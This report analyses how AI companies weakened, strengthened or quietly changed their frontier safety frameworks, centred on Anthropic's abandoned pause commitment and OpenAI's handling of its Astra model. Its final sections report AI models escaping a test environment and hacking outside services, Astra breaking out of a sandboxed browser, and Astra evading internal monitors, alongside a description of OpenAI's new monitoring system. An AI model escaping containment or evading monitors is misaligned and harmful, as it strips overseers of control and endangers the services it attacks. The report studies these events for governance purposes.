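| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Companies left weakenings entirely unannounced about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely, naming the subject without saying what they had changed. This difference depends on how the coders separated announced changes from partly announced ones, the distinction on which they agreed least.

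Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. In a specialised organisation, no single group sees every departure from the organisation's standards. The staff who write a changelog know the themes of the revision they intended, but may not notice every commitment it changed. This would explain why companies announced so many changes only in general terms, but it gives no reason for them to be vaguer about changes that weakened commitments.

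The other explanation is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977 and Nils Brunsson developed in 1989. Organisations often keep the formal structure they show outsiders separate from what they actually do. A company that did this would describe its new safeguards in detail and be less forthcoming about the ones it had relaxed. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better, but he does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people writing a changelog may be more enthusiastic about the measures they have just introduced.

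Which of the two explanations is right affects whether one exception becomes a precedent for others. If the cause is an oversight, staff may not know they have made an exception, so they can hardly cite it later to justify another. If companies are knowingly vague, their managers learn that they can relax a rule without much reaction. Changelogs alone do not show which is more common.

### What the companies changed

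Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, vaguely described the capability levels as "sharpened". One of these levels concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model would reach it if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 compared progress with "historical rates" instead and removed the "2x".

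Zhu's rules treat a change to an example as immaterial unless it alters the commitment. The "2x" figure could be read as only an example, but it was the only part of the threshold that an outsider could have checked. Google DeepMind also narrowed the threshold. The old wording covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress this much, and the new wording covers only a model that has been used that way.

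Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found further changes in the same revision. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two of the companies published new versions during the assessment. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In version 3.0, it said it might do so "if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

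Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and it published an itemised list of changes. Its strict rate of 48 percent was the lowest of the eight. It fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments but none of the six that weakened them.

xAI, the second company in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, committed in February 2025 to having outside specialists test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give such specialists unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, saying instead that it "may" do so. The February document was a draft, however, so xAI was weakening commitments it had not yet finalized.

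xAI removed more in June 2026. As late as December 2025, xAI (2025) still had its limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI said then that it planned to add more thresholds. Six months later, xAI (2026) had replaced both numbers with a requirement that risks be "acceptable", which it would decide by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also extended the framework to cover the risk of harmful manipulation, and its security goals to cover attackers backed by governments.

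The December framework had also let employees report departures from it anonymously and protected them from retaliation. xAI dropped both provisions in June, according to a comparison of the two texts by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies. This could matter more for later compliance than the loss of a number, because employees are often the only people who can notice a waiver.

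Companies sometimes disclose large changes more clearly than small ones. When Meta revised its framework in April 2026, it changed its response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its change log. Microsoft changed how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its change log described this only as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft's revision had the highest strict rate of the eight, at 86 percent.

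Stelling and colleagues contrast the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's version 3.0, for which they say Anthropic gave extensive public reasoning. Zhu found that two thirds of the changes in that version were unannounced by the strict measure. Both findings can be right, since a company can argue at length for its main change without listing the others.

### Changes in text and changes in practice

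Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, or do the reverse. The Midas Project has recorded examples of published text and practice changing separately. In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. Zhu's figures exclude the deletion because the page was not part of Anthropic's safety framework.

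The Midas Project's public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks violations as well as changes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses it to describe companies changing, evading and ignoring their rules. Gallagher writes that a week after xAI introduced its limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on the test, above the limit of 50. xAI held that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal this, because xAI had not changed the text.

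Watchtower can therefore catch exceptions that Zhu's method misses, but it cannot show how common they are, because the Midas Project reports what it happens to find and does not calculate a rate. The Midas Project is also a campaigning organisation, and Gallagher's article argues for tighter regulation.

### Does one weakening lead to another?

If weakening some commitments makes it easier to weaken others, each revision might contain a larger proportion of weakenings than the one before. Zhu did not test this, but the percentages below, newly calculated from his counts, give a rough test. The weakening share is the number of commitments weakened, removed or relocated, divided by the sum of that number and the number strengthened. The last column gives weakenings as a percentage of all commitments in the earlier version, including unchanged ones.

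| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakening share | Percentage of all earlier commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 82% | 64% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 93% | 81% |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 4 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 71% | 52% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 38% | 15% |
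| xAI first to second draft (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| xAI second draft to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 40% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 71% | 50% |

Zhu's figure of 74 percent for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is based on a total of 23 changes, but his counts of weakened and strengthened commitments add up to 24.

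From one revision to the next, the weakening share rose three times and fell three times. Anthropic's share rose, as a precedent effect would predict, while Google DeepMind's fell and xAI's fell twice before rising. Small differences in coding could also change these results. If six of the 56 weakenings in Anthropic's version 3.0 had been coded as strengthenings, its share would be 83 percent, almost the same as in the first revision. Anthropic's 100 percent in April 2026 is based on only four commitments.

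Zhu left out Google DeepMind's first revision and Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2, although 2.2 includes the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders. The tests therefore omit some of the earlier exceptions whose influence they would need to measure.

Even a steadily rising share would not prove that earlier weakenings caused later ones, since competition might have increased over the same period. A falling share would not rule out a precedent effect either, because a company that has already loosened its most demanding commitments has fewer left to loosen, so its next revision may look mild. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much pressure the company was under at each revision, which is not in its framework.

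A company might also get used to leaving changes unannounced, but the evidence for this is just as mixed. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent between its two largest revisions, but it then published redlines for its next four revisions. Google DeepMind's strict rate fell from 75 to 48 percent. xAI has never published an account of its changes, which is consistent with such a habit but does not show that the first omission led to the rest.

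The history of one commitment can be more informative than these totals. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty in August 2025, released a model that exceeded it a week later, kept the limit in December and removed it the following June. We would expect this sequence if the early exception had weakened the rule, but xAI may also have removed the limit to bring its framework into line with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The June framework takes much of its terminology from that code, and xAI removed its numerical limit on biology and chemistry questions at the same time, possibly for the same reason.

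## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

All nine versions of Anthropic's framework remain on its website, so readers can follow the pause commitment from September 2023 onwards. Anthropic kept the commitment through three revisions, while changing the rules around it, and dropped it in the fourth. Nine months later, the company held back new models even though it had dropped the commitment.

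### The rule as Anthropic wrote it in 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered its models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had a limited ability to act on their own. At each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures, mostly security, in place before it trained or stored a model, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff.

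Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet its safety requirements. It set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real concern, and it would test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning threshold in one test could therefore reach at most four times that threshold by the next, which left a 1.5-fold margin before the level of real concern.

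Anthropic promised to stop training and check the result if a test gave a warning before the containment measures were ready. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the danger was real, it would keep training paused until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

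The promise had one exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially after consulting governments. The exception did not cover ordinary competition. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

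Accounts later differed on how firm the promise was. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes the old pause commitments as "implied" and says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The original documents only partly support him. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described the system as one that "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. But in the policy itself, Anthropic wrote "We commit to pause training", and it called the main level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". The emergency clause was also much narrower than he describes. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

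### Version 2.0 keeps the promise and loosens the tests

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced a "more flexible and nuanced approach" while keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The update changed how the company would decide whether the commitment applied. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger level 3 automatically and would lead only to further study and faster preparation.

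Anthropic also broadened its escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the new clause no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Some of these changes followed directly from earlier exceptions. Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short during the first year. Two were the late tests and the substituted tasks. The others were that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the other three shortfalls by changing or clarifying the rule. One of the two lessons it drew was that it "needed to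 incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

This is the only case in the sequence where Anthropic itself gives its failure to meet a rule as a reason to loosen it. Even so, the rule may have been the problem, because the buffer depended on predictions that Anthropic said nobody could make with confidence. It would have been just as impractical if the company had never missed it. Version 2.0 also added requirements, including written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and advice from outside experts.

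### The promise to define the next level first

In 2023 Anthropic had defined only levels 2 and 3 in detail, and it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Until the company said what level 4 was and how it would test for it, nobody could tell when the next pause should begin.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025. It explained in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. In the shorter note on its website, Anthropic mentions this new commitment but not the promise it replaced.

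The change attracted attention two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had released the model without meeting its earlier promise. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered early-warning tests, and that these were still missing. He corrected his article to say that a redline on Anthropic's website discussed the change.

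Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because that policy no longer contained the promise. It had also applied the level 3 protections only as a precaution. Under the 2023 text, however, Anthropic had reached the point by which it had said the tests for level 4 would exist.

Here one revision clearly made another easier. In 2023 a safety level meant both a class of models and a set of safeguards. Version 2.0 kept only the second meaning, so a promise to define "the next level" no longer fitted the rest of the document, and the spokesperson cited the new definition to explain the change to that promise. This could have happened without anyone at Anthropic caring less about its promises, because rules in a long document depend on each other, and changing a definition can leave a commitment elsewhere without a clear meaning.

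### A narrower security standard, a week before it applied

On 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first activated its level 3 protections, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the level 3 security standard covered. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to do this by tricking the model than by stealing it. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. For automated AI research, the company was mainly worried that a model would sabotage work inside Anthropic, which does not involve theft.

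These arguments may be sound, but they do not explain the timing. Karnofsky later said that people at Anthropic had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without its new limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

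If the first group had read the old text correctly, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, grant itself a waiver or claim a level of security it did not have. Version 2.2 removed that problem by lengthening the list of attackers excluded from the policy's scope. The change was simple to draft because version 2.0 had already introduced an explicit list of attackers in and out of scope. But the approaching launch is enough to explain why Anthropic made the change that week, whatever it had done before.

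### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

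Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the threshold and the general commitment to pause. The table compares it with the version it replaced, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A duty to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
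| Existing level 3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Higher levels, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

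Anthropic's new policy still requires it to delay in two cases. The first is if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their overall level of safety before continuing. The policy does not require a pause in the situation Anthropic considered likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

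A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is very different from the 2023 footnote. Anthropic can now use other companies' models as part of its argument for going ahead, provided that it makes the argument openly.

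### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

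The thresholds had also proved much less clear than Anthropic expected. The company explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to do so, particularly when American politics favoured competitiveness over regulation.

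Some of the later requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise made it harder to assess models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the models' weights against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Everyone assessing a model knew that declaring it over a threshold could have severe consequences for the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant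 capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Any company that enforces a strict rule on itself faces a serious problem. The more it would have to give up after crossing a threshold, the more it is tempted to find that it hasn't crossed it. If its assessors give in, the company appears to keep its promise but uses the test results to make an exception, where outsiders are least likely to notice. This is also a reason to have someone outside the company make the decision, which would leave the rule intact. Anthropic required outside review of some Risk Reports, but only at a very high level of capability and only if it had withheld significant information from the public. Karnofsky said this was because outside review was still experimental and suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest were hard to find.

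Karnofsky also thought that if Anthropic kept the old policy until it needed to use the competitor clause, other developers would learn that they could scrap commitments "as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient" without alarming anyone. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain why. His argument depends on rivals distinguishing between a company that abandons a promise under immediate pressure and one that abandons it because it expects pressure later.

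### Was the promise worth keeping?

Anthropic's critics wanted different things from the promise, and some had made plans around it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The revision harmed these people even if the new policy is better, because they cannot undo those decisions.

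Williams and Freund are more concerned about future releases. Because of the promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level. Under the new arrangements, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

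They first reacted negatively but ended up somewhat in favour. They compare three courses. Anthropic could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place that a company will not follow.

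The verdict depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Neither view was tested. But the promise had an effect even without a pause. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because people across the company knew they had to meet the standard. He attributes most of this effect to the publicly declared goal and less to the fear of having to stop training. If he is right, the Roadmap can replace much of what was lost. The first evidence is mildly encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one research goal almost three months early, though it had chosen that goal partly because it looked achievable.

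The earlier revisions did not start the process that led to version 3.0. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, before versions 2.1 and 2.2 existed. Practice had not made revision easy either, as he describes a long and laborious year and wishes there had been less resistance. Version 2.0 may still have softened the reaction by weakening the promise, which made it easier to give up. Williams and Freund say they worry less than others partly because the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional, but by their own account the clause was very narrow until Anthropic broadened it in 2024.

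### Five months of smaller changes

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The changes went in both directions:

- Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and confirmed that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.
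- Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4, on 8 July, rewrote the threshold for automated AI research and changed who sees the full Risk Reports and which period they cover.

The rewritten weapons threshold is harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a moderately well-funded team with expert support. By version 3.4, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit. But the weapons now only had to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19's, rather than far more.

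The threshold for automated AI research matters more to what is left of the pause, because it defines the "highly capable" models to which both remaining duties to delay apply. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. By version 3.4, the threshold would be reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be reached if progress was double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and automation was a plausible cause.

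Doubling the rate of progress is a high threshold. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it would expect the existing trend to continue if those obstacles remained. This aim is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before either duty to delay took effect.

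In February Anthropic promised to show its full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and presented this as a check on what it withheld from the public. Five months later, in version 3.4, it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Other staff would get a copy with minimal redactions. In return, Anthropic had to disclose where it had redacted the public reports.

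Version 3.0 had required a Risk Report to cover every model that was public on the day the report was published. Another change allowed the report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed analysis, the same reason it gave in 2024 for testing less often. The next report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. Anthropic had now twice changed its rules after finding that careful work took longer than they allowed, which could reflect either a habit of relaxing its rules or an honest effort to correct them.

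### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is narrower than what Anthropic promised in 2023, because the company can still train models, use them internally and give selected customers access. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

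No written commitment appears to have required the pause. Amodei described the company's actions as voluntary and unilateral, and as first steps towards following rules he wanted Congress to adopt, including limits on the speed of AI progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force at the time, requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic had written only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

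The episode is evidence against the simplest prediction about precedent, that a company which drops its promise to pause will never pause. It does not show that the promise was unnecessary, because the old rule might have required an earlier pause, or one that also covered training.

How much the pause shows about Anthropic's commitment depends mostly on how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an ordinary exception lowered the chance that a lab was committed from 70 to 37 percent. Suppose that lab then pauses without having to. If a committed lab would do this 40 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 10 percent, the chance returns to 70 percent. But an uncommitted lab might also choose to pause if it could still sell to its largest customers, or if it hoped to influence legislation. If an uncommitted lab would pause 30 percent of the time,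 the chance rises only to 44 percent.

Even fully restored trust in Anthropic's intentions would not replace the rule. Under the 2023 policy, observers knew roughly what would start a pause and what had to happen before it could end, so they could accuse the company of breaking its commitment if it resumed too early. Anthropic can now end a voluntary pause whenever it likes without making an exception to any rule. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or an employee deciding whether to object to a launch, can rely only on the company's recent behaviour, which may change with its leaders or finances.

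A written rule could supply what is missing, and Amodei says he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. By 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page, it had not added the pause to its framework, which was still at version 3.4. The page's subtitle had changed since mid-November and now described the policy as "a voluntary framework".

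## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest danger threshold?

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company withdrew it, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped. OpenAI did face a test of its equivalent rule. Its framework required a halt to development at Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company stopped some training, continued other work on Astra, and released the model 27 days later. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its rule, because it had never published the standard for ending the halt.

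### How the framework changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical on each, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

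In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a revision, and on 15 April it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table shows the main commitments that OpenAI dropped or made conditional, and how it handled them in its change log.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with its own thresholds | Left to other policies | Announced |
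| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with chemical and biological weapons | A subject for research, with no thresholds | Announced |
| Models fine-tuned for misuse | OpenAI would test them | An example of what to test if OpenAI releases the weights | "More detail" on how it draws out abilities |
| Tests during training | Included a test whenever effective compute more than doubled | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Not mentioned |
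| Independent audits | Auditors would check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Not mentioned |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | No schedule | "Deprioritize safety drills" |

*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn's (2025) Fortune article on the revision, mentioned persuasion in its headline. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was not convinced and pointed to the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

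Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the less visible removal of a requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow subject, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. The two texts largely support him. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each type of misuse. In version 2 it promised to test a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but it mentioned fine-tuning only for models whose weights it plans to release. That does not cover the case where someone steals a closed model's weights and fine-tunes the model.

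Version 2 also made the Critical threshold in cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023 a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI could more easily have argued under the 2023 wording that Astra had not reached the threshold.

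### A halt with no written way out

If a model became Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard", but the document contained no such standard. An appendix gave example safeguards and listed security practices for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called even the High standard "super vague". OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

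Leaving the standard unwritten was not necessarily careless, because without it a Critical model would mean an automatic halt. This gave OpenAI a reason to write the standard early, but OpenAI could also end a halt by writing one that was easy to meet. A separate requirement limits that risk, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the dangers of a Critical model during development. To meet it, OpenAI must put the safeguards it lists into effect, and its leaders decide whether it has.

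In 2023 OpenAI described how it would handle a similar hypothetical case. In that example, its staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards are in place. Outside auditors, if OpenAI can find qualified ones, then check the safeguards before the model reaches the Critical level. Astra, by contrast, may already have been at that level when OpenAI's tests detected its capabilities.

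### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July some of OpenAI's other models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

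On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but allowed the others to continue. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

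On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead. OpenAI also wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

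The same post described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run models for the work it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to monitored work. If that work took up 30 percent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total.

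OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a protected web browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The release followed on 3 September. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, and to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. It also disclosed a weakness in one of its main safeguards. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

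The breach and the Astra finding came so close together that it is hard to tell which caused the pauses. Forlini notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. But in its 1 September post, OpenAI explained the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which came before the Astra finding. It had told reporters in August, though, that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. OpenAI clearly took two narrower steps because of the threshold. It paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls, and it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools.

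### Did OpenAI keep its rule?

The argument that OpenAI followed its halting rule depends on the word "specified". The rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, but doesn't require the company to publish it. OpenAI listed its new controls within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra. If that list, or a fuller internal document, was the Critical standard, the halt could end almost immediately. OpenAI would then have done more than the rule required by also pausing work that did not meet the controls.

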